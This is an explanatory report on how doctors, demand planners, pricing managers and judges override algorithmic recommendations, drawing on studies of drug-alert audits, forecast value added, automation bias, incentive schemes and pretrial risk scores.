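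*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes software at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, that held about 5,000 rules on drug interactions. Whenever a doctor ordered a drug, the software compared it with the patient's current medicines. If the combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or override the warning by choosing a reason from a list, such as "Will monitor as recommended" or "No reasonable alternatives". Less serious interactions produced a note that did not interrupt the doctor.

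A drug alert recommends that the doctor cancel or change an order, and overriding it means prescribing the drug anyway. The doctor has already chosen the drug when the alert appears, so overriding takes only a click or two, while accepting the alert means finding another treatment. By contrast, the lecturer checking an AI's grades has to do extra work only to object. This difference in effort may explain much of why doctors override alerts so freely.

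Many of the listed reasons are promises, and Slight and colleagues checked whether prescribers kept them. At 36 primary care practices between 2009 and 2011, prescribers overrode 14,966 of 24,849 warnings about serious interactions, or 60%. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. In 121 of the overrides that passed a first screening, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient. The records showed the necessary test within the time allowed, which ranged from three days for methotrexate to 12 weeks for lithium, in only 43 of them, or 35.5%. Prescribers who had promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases, or 60%.

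Senior staff physicians followed through less often than other prescribers, on roughly 47% of the overrides that passed the screening compared with about 75%. The sample contained only the heaviest overriders, so typical doctors may be more reliable.

The override reasons recorded at other hospitals are even less informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi Arabian hospitals, covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override", which is almost useless to a reviewer, for another 43.3%. They typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". An employer who adds a compulsory reason field to an AI system should expect some staff to enter similarly uninformative answers.

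### How reviewers judge an override

In an override audit, a pharmacist or doctor reviews the patient's record and decides whether dismissing the warning was reasonable. Reviewers use written criteria for each kind of alert, based on treatment guidelines and published evidence. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018), for example, overriding an allergy warning was inappropriate if the patient really had the allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and the patient was not being treated to reduce the allergy. Overriding a kidney warning was inappropriate if the patient's kidneys were impaired and the doctor had not adjusted the dose. Two reviewers judged each case separately, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

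In these audits, reviewers call an override *appropriate* if the decision made sense for that patient. This is fairer to staff than judging the decision by its outcome, because a sensible decision can still end badly.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of alert overrides. In one study, about two million outpatient drug orders set off 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged 53% of the 600 overrides they examined appropriate. In another study, which covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary of the hospital study from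 the American government's patient-safety agency, reports nearly 340,000 overrides and cautions that the results may not apply to commercial software because the hospital used an older system built in-house.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of alert:

| Reason for the alert | Outpatient alerts overridden | Outpatient overrides judged appropriate | Inpatient overrides judged appropriate |
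|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Poor kidney function | 78% | 12% | 2% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 26% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 62% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 98% |
| Another drug preferred by the hospital or insurer | 85% | 57% | 83% |

Outpatient doctors overrode allergy warnings and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings and nearly always wrong to override the kidney warnings. A manager who looked only at override rates would have missed this difference.

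The audits also have a weakness, which the row for drug interactions illustrates. Reviewers judged 12% of those outpatient overrides appropriate. Slight and colleagues studied outpatient interaction warnings from the same three years and found the same override rate, about 60%, but judged 68% of their sample appropriate, even though they had picked the doctors who overrode most often. A gap this wide probably reflects differences in the reviewers' criteria more than differences between the doctors.

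Reviewers within each study agreed closely. Poly and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But high scores show only that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, and the criteria themselves may be too strict or too lenient.

The "Inaccurate Warning" study, for example, counted an override of an interaction warning as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at risk, "despite how rare the condition may be". The reviewers found none of 15 such overrides appropriate, partly because doctors had called true warnings inaccurate. But the criterion also leaves out the harm of withholding a drug the patient needs. Under the threshold rule for overrides, a small risk can be worth taking when the alternative is worse. An employer who sets up an audit should write down the harms of both overriding and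 following a warning before the reviewers start, or they will penalize people for taking reasonable risks.

### Do inappropriate overrides hurt patients?

Another audit in Poly and colleagues' review looked for harm to patients in six intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, part of the Partners network, from July 2016 to April 2017. Staff overrode 88.5% of alerts. Two pharmacists examined 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. Separate reviewers, who did not know these verdicts, then searched the patients' records for injuries that the drug might have caused. They found 16.5 such injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

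These figures probably overstate the harm. The reviewers considered only four of the 56 injuries definite, and the others could have had another cause, such as the illness itself. Many were disturbances of the heart's electrical rhythm that appear on a recording but may cause no symptoms. The pharmacists also considered the patient's heart recording from before treatment when they judged an override, so patients whose recording was already abnormal were more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to be counted as injured later. Still, the audit identified a group of overrides that were followed by more trouble than the rest, and a hospital could concentrate on those.

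In 2015 the hospital replaced its own software, which staff had tuned for years to remove false alarms, with a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Poly and colleagues list an earlier audit of intensive care under the old system, in which 27% of overrides of kidney warnings were appropriate. Under the new system, the figure was 87.5%. The new software raised many trivial warnings about potassium and magnesium, which doctors were right to dismiss, so the increase probably owes little to better judgment about kidneys. A high rate of appropriate overrides may therefore mean only that the software gives poor alerts.

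### Alert fatigue

Researchers often blame high override rates on *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many warnings start dismissing them by habit, including the important ones. It resembles approval fatigue, except that people dismiss by habit instead of approving. In both cases, they start to choose whichever option lets them get on with their work. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic.

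A high override rate does not prove that this has happened, because dismissing a useless warning is good judgement. In the Boston intensive-care units, staff overrode 97.1% of kidney warnings but only 2.3% of warnings that a drug was unsuitable for an elderly patient. Staff who dismissed every warning unread would not have produced that difference. Yet they also overrode 29 warnings about potentially life-threatening allergies, and reviewers judged about nine of these overrides inappropriate. The staff could distinguish between types of alert and still miss important cases within a type.

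Reducing false alarms helps but does not solve the problem. Slight and colleagues chose the practices they studied because Partners had already removed many unimportant drug interaction warnings there. They still found overrides that put patients at risk of heart damage and dangerous drops in blood pressure. Doctors who have learned that a system is usually wrong may take a long time to notice that it has improved.

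### Repairing the machine

Auditing overrides can help improve the alert software as well as assess the doctors. In the "Inaccurate Warning" study, doctors had chosen "inaccurate warning" as the reason for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined 93 of these and agreed with the doctors in 61 cases, many of which pointed to a specific fault. One patient's record listed an allergy to heparin, a blood thinner, in a form that also included salt water. The software then warned against potassium chloride because it came dissolved in salt water. Another patient's seafood allergy appeared in the record as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about amiodarone, a heart drug.

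Doctors rarely corrected the records that caused these false alarms. They dismissed 48 allergy warnings as inaccurate, 40 of them appropriately, but only one allergy entry was changed during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the next doctor to order the drug would probably see the same warning. The hospital's earlier software had given doctors the option to delete a wrong allergy entry when they overrode the warning.

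Angry comments turned out to be the best source of information about faults. A student researcher at Partners noticed strong frustration in some of the explanations that staff had typed when they overrode alerts. One doctor had responded to a recommendation for a beta blocker, a common type of heart drug, with "On carvedilol!!!!!!!". Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the rule missed it because the drug database listed it under a different heading.

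Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, turned this chance discovery into a method. Of 282 rules that had raised an alert in less than two years, 120 had at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments on each of these 120 rules, examined the patients' records and compared what had happened with the rule's logic. The reviewer called a rule broken if it had raised at least one alert that its own logic did not justify. Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken. Another 13 worked as written but ignored something important in the record, such as that a patient was taking a drug only as eye drops. These 75 rules were more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

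A single comment led the hospital to correct a rule about digoxin, another heart drug. The rule was supposed to issue an alert when a patient's potassium was low, but it also did so when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, for example because the blood sample had spoiled. After the correction, the rule's alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

Aaron and colleagues also looked for a quick way to find the broken rules. Ranking rules by how often people commented on them was worse than chance. Of the top 20, 8 were faulty, while a random 20 would have contained about 12. Ranking by the share of comments with words or punctuation that suggested annoyance put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A statistical classifier trained on labelled comments found 17, which hardly justified the extra work. The hospital now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the rules the following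 day, and highlights those that suggest annoyance.

Before that, nothing had come of the comments. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) note in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that other users often cannot see the reasons doctors give, even when the doctor is addressing someone else. People who get no reply may stop writing anything useful, so an employer who asks for reasons should have somebody read them. A language model can now do the first reading. *Why do users override alerts?* describes a project at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that used one to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts.

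### An alert that doctors could hardly override

Hospitals worried about bad overrides can also make overriding harder. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan took the moderate step of asking for a password, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Two hospitals in Philadelphia went much further in a randomised trial, which investigators Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

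The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take both. Pharmacists had been phoning doctors who ordered the two together, but some doctors went ahead anyway. From August 2006, nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners either continued under this arrangement or got a new alert that blocked the order. Those who got the alert could bypass it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

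The block had a large effect on whether clinicians reordered the drug. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder it within ten minutes, which happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although a difference remained at the end.

The investigators also checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The delays caused no detectable injury, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early. At the outset, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether denying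 it to half the clinicians was ethical.

The blocked orders involved 52 patients, so the four who had a delay or missed treatment were about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had counted how many bleeds it prevented. The measure of success could not settle the question either, because a doctor who gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed would have counted as a success.

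The trial does not show that restricting overrides is always wrong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But it also mentions a heart-surgery unit where infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of antibiotics. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every patient, and a block stops a clinician who might notice an exception from acting on it. If an employer blocks some overrides of an AI, staff need a fast way to reach someone who can lift the block, and somebody should look for cases where the block did harm.

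### Having to write down a reason

A gentler restraint leaves the decision with the doctor but makes the reason visible to others. A trial published in 2016 tested this with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as influenza and acute bronchitis. USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a 'Nudge;' Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard* describes the three methods. The first, "accountable justification", prompted clinicians for a written reason whenever they prescribed an antibiotic, and added it to the patient's record unless they cancelled the prescription. The second suggested other treatments. In the third, "peer comparison", a monthly email showed clinicians whether they were among the "top performers" with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. Some practices used several methods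 and some used none.

After 18 months, accountable justification and peer comparison had each reduced inappropriate prescribing significantly more than no intervention, but suggesting alternatives had not. Clinicians could ignore a suggestion privately, whereas a colleague might read the reason they wrote in the record and find it unconvincing.

The researchers then ended the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% of visits in the practices that had required a justification. In the control practices it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, so the gap shrank from about eight percentage points to less than two and was no longer statistically significant. In the practices that had received peer-comparison emails, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%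 and stayed significantly below the control rate. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image.

Other evidence is less favourable to peer comparison. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices that had combined a training session with similar feedback. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, so about half of the improvement disappeared. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* piloted the same three methods. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, but no single method had a significant effect. All participants had taken a short course and knew about the study, either of which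 could have changed their behaviour.

An employer should therefore plan to keep a justification requirement in place for as long as it wants the effect. It should also be clear about which decisions it wants to discourage. The antibiotic trial counted only illnesses for which the drugs are inappropriate, so almost any reduction in prescribing was an improvement. Some overrides of an AI are right and others are wrong, and having to write a reason will discourage both. If staff already accept too many of the AI's mistakes, requiring reasons only from those who disagree with it, as some courts do with judges, could make the problem worse. The employer could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, including some where the overseer agreed with the AI.

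### When the machine gives a diagnosis

Drug alerts interrupt a doctor who has already made a decision. An AI that reads scans or tissue samples often supplies the decision, so a doctor who does nothing accepts it. The typical mistake may then shift from overriding correct alerts to accepting wrong answers. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, for example, pathology experts changed 38 right answers to match the AI's wrong ones.

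An audit like those of drug alerts would have missed all 38, because reviewers in those audits examined only overrides. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, an auditor who examined only the skilled reviewer's 68 overrides would never see the 20 errors among the 932 acceptances. A random sample of 100 acceptances would contain only about two of them, so the auditor would do better to pick cases where an error is more likely, such as those where the AI's confidence was low or a later test contradicted its recommendation.

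Reviewers would also find it harder to tell who was right. A pharmacist can check a prescription against a guideline the same day, but it may take a biopsy or months of follow-up to learn whether a scan showed early cancer. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whom both they and the AI consider healthy, so the audit is least likely to find the cancers that both missed, which are the ones that matter most. A panel of specialists who examine the scan without seeing the AI's answer could find some of these cancers, but it would be expensive.

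Repairs would also be harder. Aaron and colleagues could trace a complaint about carvedilol to a missing category and correct it. A learned model has no written rule to compare with its output, so one angry comment shows that something went wrong but seldom why. Comments would still be useful in bulk. If many doctors complain about scans from the same type of scanner, for instance, the hospital can stop using the AI on those scans while the developer investigates.

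A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors still exercise judgement also needs a record of what they thought before they saw the AI's answer, as Rosbach and colleagues had. Recording a first opinion in every case would use up much of the time the AI is supposed to save, but a hospital could do it for a small random sample of cases.

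## Sales forecasts and store orders: scoring and rewarding overrides

An employer can reward correct overrides only if it can tell which ones were correct. A supermarket can often tell within weeks, while a hospital may need months to find out whether a doctor was right to overrule a machine. The supermarket's software forecasts how many units of a product will sell, an employee called a demand planner can change the forecast, and the sales figures show which number was closer. Demand planning is therefore the best natural test of rewarding correct overrides.

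The planner's forecast also has little effect on what customers want, so the company can measure the machine's error even when nobody followed its forecast. The main exception is when a shelf runs empty, because sales then reflect stock rather than demand. Most of the software in these studies uses statistics or optimisation and is simpler than a modern AI, but the scoring works for any machine that recommends a number.

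### Forecast value added

*Forecast value added* is the machine's error minus the error that remains after the planner's adjustment. It is positive when the planner helped and negative when the planner did harm. Doherty (2024), in *Overview of Forecast Value Added*, describes it as a way to cut waste by evaluating what each department, such as sales or finance, contributes to a forecast. The numbers in this example are invented:

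| Product | Machine's forecast | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Machine's error | Error after adjustment | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun cream | 500 | 350 | 320 | 180 | 30 | 150 |
| Soup | 200 | 210 | 195 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Biscuits | 300 | 420 | 340 | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| Total | | | | 225 | 125 | 100 |

The planner lowered the sun cream forecast because of cold weather, raised the soup forecast slightly on a hunch and raised the biscuit forecast for a promotion. Two of these overrides made the forecasts less accurate, but all three together reduced the total error from 225 units to 125.

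The planner adjusted the biscuit forecast in the right direction but went too far. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the machine's error, and this one was 120 units against an error of 40. An adjustment in the wrong direction always increases the error by its full size.

### Which adjustments helped

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual outcomes. The companies were a retailer, a food company, a drug company's subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain, according to an earlier article on the same research, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). Planners had adjusted 75% of the forecasts. Across the three companies other than the retailer, their adjustments lowered the average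 percentage error by 3.6 points.

This modest gain was the net result of some very good adjustments and many poor ones. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments did much better than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the gain would have been over 20 points. They attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

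A small adjustment in the right direction reduces the forecast error by about the size of the adjustment, and one in the wrong direction increases it by the same amount. Planners who react to random movements in a sales graph will get the direction right about half the time and will sometimes overshoot, so on average they make the forecasts slightly worse. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some planners made these small adjustments to show they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, because they later grow tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

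Planners need nerve to make a large adjustment, because senior managers may ask questions if it fails. Fildes and Goodwin think planners therefore make large adjustments only when they have good information. If so, some fear of blame improved the overrides. But the data include only the adjustments planners made, so they cannot show how many useful corrections planners were too nervous to attempt.

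The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the likeliest sales. The researchers had therefore scored them against the wrong target when they initially found that upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. The forecasters had never defined their own target or decided what risk of running out was acceptable. Before scoring overrides of an AI, an employer has to settle what the overseer and the AI are each trying to achieve.

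Newer evidence is no more favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Planners showed little sign of making good use of relevant information the software lacked, and seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Statistically correcting for their biases improved the adjusted forecasts, so a company can sometimes improve an override instead of accepting it unchanged or rejecting it.

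### Where people beat the machine

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool affected profit at a car parts retailer. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

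This is probably because a new product's short sales history gives the tool little to learn from, while a merchant may know why customers want the product. Old products have years of data and fewer surprises. A company that saw only the overall loss might abolish overrides and lose the gains on its newest products.

Prices are harder to score than forecasts because the company sees only what it sold at the price it charged. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the online fashion retailer Zalando solved this problem by ignoring some overrides at random. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. An algorithm sets the company's discounts separately for each country, and category managers can propose larger ones. The managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm cannot observe, but their discount for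 a product is the same in every country.

The researchers ranked the managers' proposed prices by how their predicted profit margins compared with those of the algorithm's prices. Within the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of products without the managers' knowledge. Over 15 days, blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%.

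A second experiment covered the whole range in eight countries for 13 days. On products that managers had repriced, blocking every override reduced revenue by 38% but had no significant effect on profit overall. The effect on profit again depended on how the overrides were ranked. Blocking those ranked in the better half reduced profit, so those managers had been right to intervene. Blocking those in the worse half appeared to raise profit, but this result was not statistically significant. The experiment was also too short to show what happened to the unsold clothes.

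Zalando could thus predict which overrides were likely to help. An employer could use such predictions to send doubtful overrides to a second person. Using them to block overrides is riskier, because the predictions come from the company's own algorithms and may be least accurate in the unusual cases where a human is most needed.

### What moved managers at Zara

The clothing chain Zara had already tried paying people for results. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how its managers used software that recommends prices for clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, the software increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara left the final decision to a manager for each country, whose pay was proportional to revenue, and expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

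In the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the software's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. They had aimed to sell everything by the end of the sales before they had the software, and they seem to have kept that aim even though leaving some stock unsold can bring in more money. The longer a product's stock looked likely to last, the more often they overruled the software.

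When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own shops overruled the software more, while franchise managers overruled it slightly less. The increase was perhaps because Zara's own managers fell back on their old habit of merging price categories to save effort.

In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to other managers', and by 15.3 points among those who had followed the software least. Some of that larger rise may be chance, since people with unusually low figures in one season tend to move back towards the average. Zara also made the change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised trial.

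Revenue improved too, but following the software more often is not a goal in itself. Zara's experience suggests that paying people for overall results may not change their behaviour if they are watching a different number on the screen. Overseers of an AI who are rewarded on a particular measure would also need regular feedback on that measure and a benchmark to compare it with.

### What people have to answer for

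Overseers may respond to accountability even when no money is involved. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same benefit among people who felt accountable.

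Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes the kind of task this group used. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid signaled when to respond. In one experiment, the aid failed to signal six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. In another experiment, neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on the screen reduced errors, but teaching students about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, from 3.84 times out of six to 2.59.

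Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put professional airline pilots through simulated flights and found that, by contrast, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are used to being responsible for passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand for an explanation probably adds little.

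A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students use an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable to identify targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, except those who were held accountable.

Accountability for results can also work over a longer period. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for their accuracy outperformed those held accountable only for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The second group was better at sharing knowledge. Participants had no AI to overrule, so the result supports scoring outcomes in general more than any particular reward for overrides.

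Accountability may do harm if people expect more blame for contradicting a machine than for following it. The mock jurors described earlier judged radiologists most harshly for missing something the AI had found. Brown University also reports that jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. In the version where the AI had also missed the brain bleed, this information cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. The researchers say such information also increased sympathy for radiologists who contradicted the AI.

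Managers who review a mistaken override could also see the AI's error rate. Printing it on the review form would cost almost nothing, although nobody has shown that managers react to it as mock jurors do. The other remedy from that research, having the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's answer, takes more of the radiologist's time, and Penn State notes that such changes have costs.

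### Can overseers find the errors?

Bonuses do not help people correct mistakes they cannot see. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment in which Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students to predict how other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from a person. The researchers had made the two estimates almost identical, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

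Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But they adjusted the model's estimates less often than almost identical estimates from people. Whether an estimate came from the model or a person, they were less likely to adjust it if its error was large than if it was small, and when they did adjust estimates with large errors, they changed them less. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

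These students deferred, while the British planners changed three quarters of their forecasts. The planners knew their products, and making adjustments was part of their job, whereas the students had only a short profile to go on. Someone in the students' position has no good way to recognise a large error, and paying for correct overrides might just encourage more guessing.

### Four problems with paying for each correct override

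A bonus could in principle cancel out the blame for a mistaken override. In the invented example from the start, penalties of 1 for a wrong acceptance and 4 for a wrong override gave the overseer a threshold of 80%, compared with the organisation's 10%. To lower the overseer's threshold to 10%, the bonus for each correct override would have to be 35, since 4/(4 + 1 + 35) is 10%. Cutting the penalty for a wrong override from 4 to about 0.11 would have the same effect without paying anyone, so reducing blame looks like the cheaper place to start.

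An employer that still wants to pay a bonus must know what would have happened without the override, and often it can't. If a bank employee refuses a loan that an AI recommended, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid, but if the employee makes a loan the AI advised against, the bank will see the result. A bonus based on visible results would therefore reward lending against the AI's advice and ignore refusals, however sensible. Zalando's random blocking removes this bias, but an employer can hardly ignore a doctor's objections at random to find out whether patients are harmed. It would have to pay for an independent review instead.

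Luck is a problem even when all the results are visible. If the bonus for a correct override equals the fine for a harmful one, an employee gains on average only from overrides that are more than 50% likely to be correct. To match the 10% threshold in the example, the bonus would need to be nine times the fine. Luck also makes skill slow to detect. If a planner's adjustments help 55% of the time, it takes about 400 of them to rule out luck by a common test, which requires the difference from a coin toss to be twice its standard error. A planner can make that many in a few months, but a doctor who rarely disagrees with an AI may not do so in a career.

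Accurate machines make the sample even smaller because they give reviewers fewer errors to catch. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of a machine's errors and another catches 30%. If the machine makes ten errors in a year and both reviewers see them all, the weaker reviewer will catch at least as many as the stronger one about 12% of the time. With three errors a year, that happens about 35% of the time, and an annual bonus starts to depend heavily on luck. Employers can get a larger sample by pooling several years or planting extra errors.

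The last problem is that staff can game the bonus. Planners already make many tiny adjustments without a bonus, and paying for every helpful one would give them a reason to make more. An overseer can also pick the easy cases, where the machine's mistake is obvious and a colleague would have caught it anyway, and leave the hard ones alone. Worse, the bonus gives staff a reason to keep the machine faulty. In the Boston hospital, such a scheme would pay every doctor who dismissed the same false allergy warning, and the payments would stop once a doctor corrected the patient's record.

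If the employer pays for correct overrides and does not penalise harmful ones, a reviewer earns the most by rejecting everything. With 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer would collect 50 bonuses and reject 950 correct recommendations. If the organisation loses 9 units for each missed error and 1 for each wrongly rejected recommendation, as assumed earlier, it would lose 950 units, compared with 450 if the reviewer had accepted everything.

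### Paying for overall accuracy

The alternative is to reward the accuracy of all the overseer's decisions, including decisions not to override. Tiny adjustments and easy cases then earn little, because they hardly change the total error. In the example with sun cream, soup and biscuits, a scheme that gives 1 for each helpful override and deducts 1 for each harmful one would leave the planner with a score of minus 1, despite having removed 100 units of error. A scheme based on total error would reward the planner for the sun cream override while still counting the mistakes on soup and biscuits.

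Total accuracy may mostly reflect the machine's performance, so someone who accepts everything from an excellent AI will have an excellent record. Total forecast value added corrects for this by comparing the person's error with the machine's, so a person who never changes anything scores zero. But it favours people who work with a poor machine, since they have more errors to correct. Bonuses should therefore depend on comparisons between people with similar cases and the same machine, and staff who help to repair the machine need a separate reward.

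The accountability experiments support this broader measure, since students became less biased when they had to answer for accuracy or overall performance. Employers could also give more weight to cases where human judgement is likely to help, such as products with growing sales at the car-parts retailer or, as in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, cases where the AI has low confidence.

None of these studies is a field trial in which an employer paid overseers of an AI for correct overrides, so the evidence for paying them comes from laboratory tasks and from businesses that rewarded something else. A company that learns outcomes quickly and reliably could run such a trial cheaply by publishing scores for every team, randomly choosing some teams to receive a bonus based on total value added, and comparing their results with those of the other teams over a year or more. Where outcomes are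 slow, rare or visible only for the option taken, an employer would probably do better to protect overseers from blame for reasonable overrides than to pay them for correct ones.

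## Bail hearings: judges who must explain a departure from the risk score

American courts have produced some of the longest records of people overruling an algorithm. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns how that person would have behaved if released, but economists have found a way to estimate it.

### From a score to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, set conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money as bail, or order detention. A *pretrial risk score* predicts whether a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Most scores come from checklists that add up points for things like age and past arrests, so they are much simpler than a modern AI.

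Officials must then decide which scores lead to which recommendations. In one large mid-Atlantic city, defendants get a score from 1 to 6 for their risk of missing court dates and another for their risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests always produces a recommendation to detain, which happens in about 16% of cases. The cut-off depends on how officials weigh a possible crime against a person's time in jail, so a judge can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

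*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that recommendations changed judges' decisions in Kentucky even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Judges could already see the predictions when a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for lower-risk defendants. A judge who wanted money bail anyway had to give a reason. The economist Alex Albright compared cases with and without the new recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

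Albright's results fit the explanation that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone and that person then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation in defense, which a judge who rejected it cannot do. The recommendations put a new label on an old prediction, so they should not have changed decisions if judges had used them only to learn about risk.

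### How the effect faded

The law professor Megan Stevenson followed Kentucky's decisions for several years in a study published in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law changed, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The study also found that the law only slightly increased the number of people who actually left jail, and that missed court dates and crime before trial increased too.

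In the antibiotic trial described earlier, the effect of having to justify a prescription largely disappeared once the prompts stopped. In Kentucky, the law's effect shrank even though judges still had to give reasons, so keeping such a duty in place may not be enough to preserve its effect.

The judges also overruled the advice more over time, whereas the usual worry is that overseers will defer more. They had set bail for years before the law, so overruling meant going back to a habit. An employee who has only ever worked with an AI has no such habit, and may well defer more over time.

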